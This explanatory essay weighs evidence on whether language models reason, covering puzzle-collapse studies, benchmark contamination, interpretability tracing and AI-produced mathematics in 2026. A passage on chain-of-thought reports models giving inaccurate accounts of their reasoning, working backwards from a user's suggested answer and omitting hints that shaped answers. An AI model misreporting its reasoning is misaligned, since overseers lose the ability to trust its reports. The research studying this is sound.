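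Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says the language model Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the models were reaching their output limits or cutting long answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

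The next table uses his estimate of ten tokens per move. The last two columns give the chance that a solver gets the whole list right if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | All correct at 99% | All correct at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
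| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list the moves for 15 disks, but this limit cannot explain failures at eight. Lawsen accepts this and attributes those failures to the models choosing to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Choosing to stop early would not explain an illegal move made before stopping. The revised version also leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

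They replied that the training data probably contains standard programs for solving the Tower of Hanoi. They are surely right, since the puzzle is a stock exercise in programming courses, so writing the program shows little about reasoning. But that also makes the puzzle a strange choice for a test meant to avoid contamination.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles could not be solved, was correct. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple group had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The revised version keeps to five pairs or fewer, and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle takes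 only 11 moves to solve.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable river crossings, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of the solution alone did not explain its failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, but Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in dialogue, they had trouble from four disks up and often cycled indefinitely through legal moves.

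The last two columns of the table show that small errors made at a steady rate would also look like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea by asking for only the first part of a ten-disk solution and varying the number of moves requested. The disks' labels are shuffled so that a memorised list of moves would not help. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve fitted a formula for accumulating random errors. On this account, the models have the right method but occasionally make mistakes in carrying it out.

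A small, constant risk of error on each move explains the general shape of the collapse well, but not all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If the risk per move were constant, the number of disks would not affect how far the model tended to get before failing. The Apple group also reported that making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token did not prevent the collapse. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but not errors in the calculation behind each token.

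The puzzle is still a useful test for newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, this one among them, and describes the same compounding of local errors. However, a higher limit on how many moves a model can write out correctly would not show much about human-level reasoning, because few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and those who did would need to check their work.

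### Leaked answers and broken questions

Researchers alter problems because they suspect, with good reason, that the originals have contaminated the training data. Shojaee and colleagues compared two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the models did worse on it. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 problems and answers had been online long enough to get into the models' training data.

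Landgrebe and Smith collect further evidence for their case against machine intelligence. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects all forms of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.

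Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software and pass the project's own tests. Leading models were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions.

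The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Leaked solutions raise a model's score and flawed tests lower it, so a score near 80% might overstate or understate what the model can do.

A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, was meant to be harder to contaminate. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, against over 70% for comparable models on the older test. They grant that its tasks are longer and harder, but take the gap as a sign that models handle unfamiliar problems badly. The 23% figure was long out of date when they cited it in October 2026. OpenAI had reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, although developers' own tests are not always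 comparable with outside ones. An audit of SWE-bench Pro also judged about 30% of its tasks broken. If those tasks reject correct work, the highest possible score is around 70%, so 55.6% is closer to the maximum than it seems.

### Games without instructions

Examiners can also make up new problems and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The test consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, in which a player has to act to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments.

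At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it treats every developer's model alike. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it.

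Exploring a game produces a long record of moves and results. Context-management software, part of the harness around a model, determines how much of this record to keep, shorten or drop. It can help a model keep track of a rule it discovered 200 moves ago, but the model has to discover the rule itself. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The headline would be right if a weak model did about as well with the same software. If the software helps only a model that can already work out the games, both contribute to the result. Examiners would have to run several models with each harness to find out how much the model and the harness each contribute.

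The model and its software together are a machine, so 99.9% is the relevant figure for whether a machine can do this. The safer figure for the language model by itself is 62.7%. Both are far above the 0.5% of six months earlier. Some of the rise may have come from developers training their models on games of this type once the format was public. That would make the test less unfamiliar than it was in March, though practice on some games helps with others only if the model learns something general from it.

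The result also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail whenever examiners update their tests with unseen material. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the kind of test they asked for, and a model passed most of it. They can correctly reply that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like an open environment. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

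### People and altered problems

People fail on altered problems too. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Usually, fewer than one person in ten gets it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a logically equivalent problem about who may drink beer, using cards for beer, cola, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old.

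The critics' argument about models would also imply that the students were recalling a familiar rule about bars rather than reasoning, and some psychologists would say something close to this. People also try to answer impossible questions. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them used the numbers to produce an age. The children had learned that school problems have answers, much as the models in Golsefid's tests seem to have.

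So a drop in scores on altered problems separates machines from people only if people take the same altered test and do better. ARC-AGI-3 includes such a comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared their models only with an imagined pupil. Most people would presumably ignore the detail about the small kiwis, but how many would is uncertain without testing them.

In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. English grammar permits "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped". (The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse escaped.) Most people get lost in this sentence, and linguists usually attribute that to limited memory rather than a gap in their knowledge of grammar. A defender of language models can similarly argue that a model that writes a correct program for the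 Tower of Hanoi and then gets move 40 wrong has made an error of performance rather than competence.

This explanation could excuse any failure, so it is useful only if it predicts when the failure will go away. People can work out what happened to the mouse if they have a pencil. Better management of context took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9%, as we would expect if its remaining errors came mostly from losing track. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time should have helped in the same way on the Tower of Hanoi, but the model still failed at about eight disks. The explanation seems weaker there, and the model probably had some difficulty with the puzzle itself.

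## What is found inside large models when they solve problems

Three different programs could answer 36 + 59 correctly. One looks up the sum among 10,000 stored answers, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Another combines rough rules about the size of a sum with rules about its last digit. The third adds column by column and carries. All three would get full marks on a test with only two-digit numbers, so the test could not distinguish them. Altered problems can expose a program that only recalls answers, but they are worse at distinguishing a combination of rules from a general procedure, because a good combination of rules also solves many new problems.

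Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the procedure it uses to solve a problem. Much of the most detailed work is Anthropic's research on its own Claude models, so checks by outsiders are especially valuable.

### How researchers trace a computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a more readable substitute, which they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method works roughly like this:

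1. Train a second network to imitate parts of the model. It has 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing.
2. Label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature that responds to Houston, the Alamo and Texan law might get the label "Texas".
3. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and discard the weak connections. This gives a wiring diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
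4. Go back to the original model, weaken or strengthen the labelled features, and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The diagram alone is only a hypothesis, because it describes the substitute, which is an imperfect copy. The changes to the original model test that hypothesis. They show whether the network uses a piece of information, whereas a probe shows only whether the network contains it.

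Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The cases can therefore refute the claim that language models *never* work in a certain way, but they can't show how often models work that way.

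### A capital city in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, its answer was not a capital. They replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It is hard to see how a memorised sentence about Dallas could produce that answer.

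The diagram also contained a connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. So the model had both a learned association and a two-step inference, and both led to the same answer. Association and reasoning are therefore each a partly correct description of its behaviour on this prompt.

### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

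This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify the answer. The exact path needs only a table of the 100 pairs of single digits, like the one children memorise.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a more critical conclusion in 2024. As Lindsey and colleagues summarise it, they found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general algorithm. These heuristics are many narrow rules, each of which recognises a pattern in the inputs and promotes the answers that fit it. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark later found evidence of a more unified method. In this method, models represent numbers along a helix, and adding works partly like turning the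 hand of a clock. On a dial with ten hours, moving 6 places on from 9 lands on 5, the last digit of 15.

These findings are more alike than their labels make them seem. A set of narrow rules that together gives the right answer for every pair of numbers is a general procedure for those numbers. The important question is where the rules stop working. For two-digit numbers, the estimate has to be within 5 of a sum below 200. For six-digit numbers, it would have to be within 5 of a sum that can approach two million, and a path that only estimates roughly is unlikely to be that accurate. A model that relied on this method alone should therefore get the approximate size and last digit of long sums right but make mistakes in the middle digits. Column addition doesn't have this weakness, so the critics are partly right.

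On the other hand, the model applied its narrow rules very widely. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the citation asks for a sum, so the model must have had some way of recognising that addition was appropriate. (The researchers could not explain how it did this.)

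### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model produces one word at a time, and they expected it to start the next line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made words earlier in the line, such as "like", more probable, because "like a" leads naturally to an animal. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them worked only at the line break.

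They then tried 25 other poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point. In 70% of cases the model ended the line with the inserted word, usually after a sensible lead-up. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features.

The rhyme experiments show that a model can take later words into account. Some people infer that it cannot, because the first stage of training scores only its prediction of the next word. But human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a network that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better.

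### Unspoken words in newer models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied newer Claude models with a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the numbers at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They average this over 1,000 texts:

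$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *t′* is the same position or any later one. The researchers multiply the model's current numbers by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's last step, which turns numbers into words. This gives a ranked list of words that the current numbers tend to make the model output. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text.

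Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Its middle layers contained a pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unstated middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

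Changing the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than changing the answer, as one would expect if the model used that step to work out the answer. If the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of "6", and the swap changed the answer directly, inserting "ant" and inserting "6" should have taken effect at about the same depth. Opus 4.5 showed a similar order in a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

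Gurnee and colleagues also found tasks that did *not* depend on these unspoken words. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
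| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

So the model used the unspoken word to answer questions about the language, but it could write Spanish without that word. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active of these word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The most severe version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but scores on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly changed. This weakens the case for using multiple-choice scores as evidence of reasoning, because a model could keep its score after losing nearly all its ability to answer two-step questions.

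### What the study does not claim, and what outsiders made of it

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that language models reproduce the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether the models experience anything. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

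The lens detects only concepts that the model can name with a single token, and some of the lists it returns make no sense to human readers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the model connects the three, and much of reasoning consists of connecting things correctly.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly discuss consciousness. The contribution most relevant to reasoning is by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's group studying the inner workings of language models. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public parameters. He was less sure that all the finer details would hold for other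 models.

Nanda also considered a rival explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a vague "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without identifying the country as France, which would be closer to association than to inference. He thinks the difference in timing between the two kinds of swap makes this unlikely for Claude. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, changing the answer worked about as well as changing the middle step, so association may be enough to explain those cases.

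### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the trace showed that the model had used a different one. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

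A chain of thought can help a model produce its answer, but it can also mislead readers about how the model got there. In one test, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It could not calculate the cosine, but the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and a trace of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to fit them. On a problem the model could do, the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written steps, and misleading suggestions did not change the final answer.

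Models trained to reason also leave things out of their written reasoning. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

But the written steps also help produce the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the unspoken words, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered immediately. The text probably stored intermediate results in place of the unspoken words. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and still omit some of what determined the answer, which makes it an unreliable record of a model's reasons. These omissions matter less for judging the result,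 since a mathematician can check a written proof without knowing how its author found it.

People are unreliable about their own reasons too. Dehaene and colleagues mention choice blindness, which Petter Johansson and others demonstrated in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then secretly handed over the photograph of the other face. Most people did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. If a false account of one's own thinking were enough to show an inability to reason, we would have to conclude that people cannot reason either.

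### What is left of "mere pattern matching"

In the experiments, replacing one internal concept with another produced new answers that were correct for the replacement. In the cases tested, this refutes the claim that language models only store text and repeat it, which is what some people mean when they call them mere pattern matchers.

Others mean that a model goes straight from the words of the prompt to an answer, without intermediate steps. This is false as a general description of the Claude models, which used "Texas" and "spider" as intermediate steps. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection of commentaries, say that the 2026 findings point strongly away from the idea of models as "stochastic parrots" that only regurgitate learned associations. They are right that the models do more than this, but association is still a large part of what the models do, as the direct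 connection from Dallas to Austin shows, and it may be all that some questions require.

The best-supported description of how large models solve problems is a patchwork of many partial rules. Training kept these rules because they improved predictions or earned rewards, and they may fail outside the range of problems that shaped them. The evidence on arithmetic fits this description well. The description gives critics a real reason to expect failures, but they still have to show where the failures occur and that people do better there. Human arithmetic is also something of a patchwork of memorised sums, estimates and tricks for particular numbers.

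A model that gets 95 by combining an estimate with a last digit has added as well as someone who carried the 1. If we judge by performance, using a method that no school teaches matters only if it makes the model fail where a competent person would succeed. The model would probably fail if it had to answer six-digit sums immediately, but so would most people. With paper, a person would add the columns one at a time, and a model that writes out its steps can do the same.

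A more serious limitation is that the traced problems are small. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two steps, while a research problem in mathematics may take thousands, including some nobody has thought of before. Finding "spider" in the middle layers shows that these networks can draw an inference, but gives little indication of how many they can combine or whether the result would be new to an expert.

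## New results in mathematics and science, and how experts judge them

The inferences that researchers have traced inside language models are only a few steps long. A proof in research mathematics may take thousands of steps, and for an open problem, nobody knows the steps beforehand. In 2026, language models began to solve open problems, including some that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

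### Why an open problem is a better test

If a problem really is unsolved, its answer cannot have been in a model's training data, which removes the main doubt about benchmark scores. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed them as open because he did not know of those solutions.

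In mathematics, a computer can also check the reasoning. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is prime. If a programmer typed "odd" in place of the second "prime", the statement would be easy to prove, since every prime except 2 is odd, and the kernel would accept the proof.

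Writing proofs in Lean used to take people a very long time, but models now do much of this work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and that a startup found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while translating another famous proof.

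### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

When an AI company announces that its model has solved a problem, readers can rarely tell how many failures came before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to supply the missing figures. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 open problems on his website. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution to any of them had to be worthy of a high-level journal.

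Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers from 2022 or earlier, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied software. It solved five problems in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

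| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successes cost little, and nearly all the money was spent on failures. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, so those solutions were not luck. But another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced nothing, and a few more tries made no difference for most of the problems on the list.

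The same model got a nearly perfect score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, another Epoch benchmark meant to be extremely hard. Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose writers already know the answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The comparison with 3% on the Erdős problems is not quite fair, because Tier 4 does not require a Lean proof and Bloom chose problems that nobody had solved. Still, a model can evidently get a nearly perfect score on a very hard exam and fail at nearly all the open problems on a list like Bloom's.

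Epoch's figure was also soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them by a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but nobody had shown whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

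OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had constructed such a breakdown. In this construction, a swirl of fluid spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

OpenAI's staff did much of the managing. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and used a program to pass useful ideas between groups. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put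 the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million. By OpenAI's account, the mathematical ideas came from the agents, so this was a success for a machine, though the machine was thousands of copies of a model and people allocated the work.

There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI reached its result independently. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on the same problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI seemed to know far more about their work than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even an unpublished idea can therefore reach a model if its author has typed it into a chatbot. OpenAI also says the pair had by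 then solved only a version without viscosity. If so, copying cannot be the whole explanation.

Most mathematicians who commented believe the result because OpenAI also published a Lean version that passes the check. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one people have been struggling to read.

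### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems addressed in them, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234, or just under 6% of all the problems tried) and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

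This success rate would be low for an exam, but mathematicians had failed to solve any of these problems. The model also had much less help than it did with Navier–Stokes. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model usually received a single prompt, which told it to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

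The mathematician Henry Wilton objected, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that OpenAI had not said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The total of 4,000 does give a rough overall failure rate, but he is right that OpenAI did not explain how it chose the problems. If its staff chose ones that looked suitable for a model, the 6% is weak evidence of how the model would do on other open problems.

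Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 by 10 October. They count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

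The most admired result concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are below a number *x*, and the size of its error depends on where a certain function, the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. Suppose that none of these zeros has a real part above θ. Then, ignoring some smaller factors,

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; x^{\theta}$$

The Riemann hypothesis is that θ can be ½. Before October, nobody had proved the bound for any θ below 1. The manuscript proves it for θ = ⅞. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below *x* = 10<sup>24</sup>. For that *x*, the manuscript's result limits the error to about 10<sup>21</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>12</sup> if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

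Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said the result would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human, as quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*. The result has a Lean proof, which an outsider has replicated, and its formal statement is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for a mistake about what was proved. Human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

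Other results are much less secure. As of late November, nobody had verified the same release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. Until outsiders can read the proof, the claim is hardly evidence that the result is correct.

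Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced two more results that day and published the model's output for both. One was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is related to the problem of turning a thin needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible. The other was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption in computer science that puts a lower limit on the time needed to solve certain NP-hard problems. Even if correct, the disproof would not make those problems tractable, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential time and still slower than the polynomial time that counts as fast. It therefore does not affect the Ingenia theorem.

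### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof-checkers that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

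Several days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) noted that no outsider had yet reported checking whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. By 28 November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) had reported that researchers had verified the solution. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, had said he was 98 or 99% confident.

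Alpöge said that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he said, and supplied key steps, including the length of a long chain of mathematical transformations that the argument depends on. He admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account is strong evidence that a model can contribute reasoning that a leading mathematician could not easily supply, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, because choosing the right approach to a famous problem may be the hardest part.

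### Recombining known methods

A sceptic can accept all these proofs and say that the models assembled them from methods people had invented, which is clearly true to some extent. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose reactions Proofs and Prompts collected, likes to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found this favourite trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

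Sauer introduced the story by saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If recombining known methods didn't count as reasoning, most published mathematics wouldn't either. Being able only to recombine methods would be a serious limitation for models if people regularly did something else, such as inventing a concept that changes a field. People rarely do this, and a competent person can reason well without ever having done it.

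The proof about θ = ⅞ seems to fall between recombination and invention. According to Leech and colleagues, it establishes a new sieve (a method for counting primes), and its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. They also cite a mathematician who considered its originality "nothing much". But the number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined anyone proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

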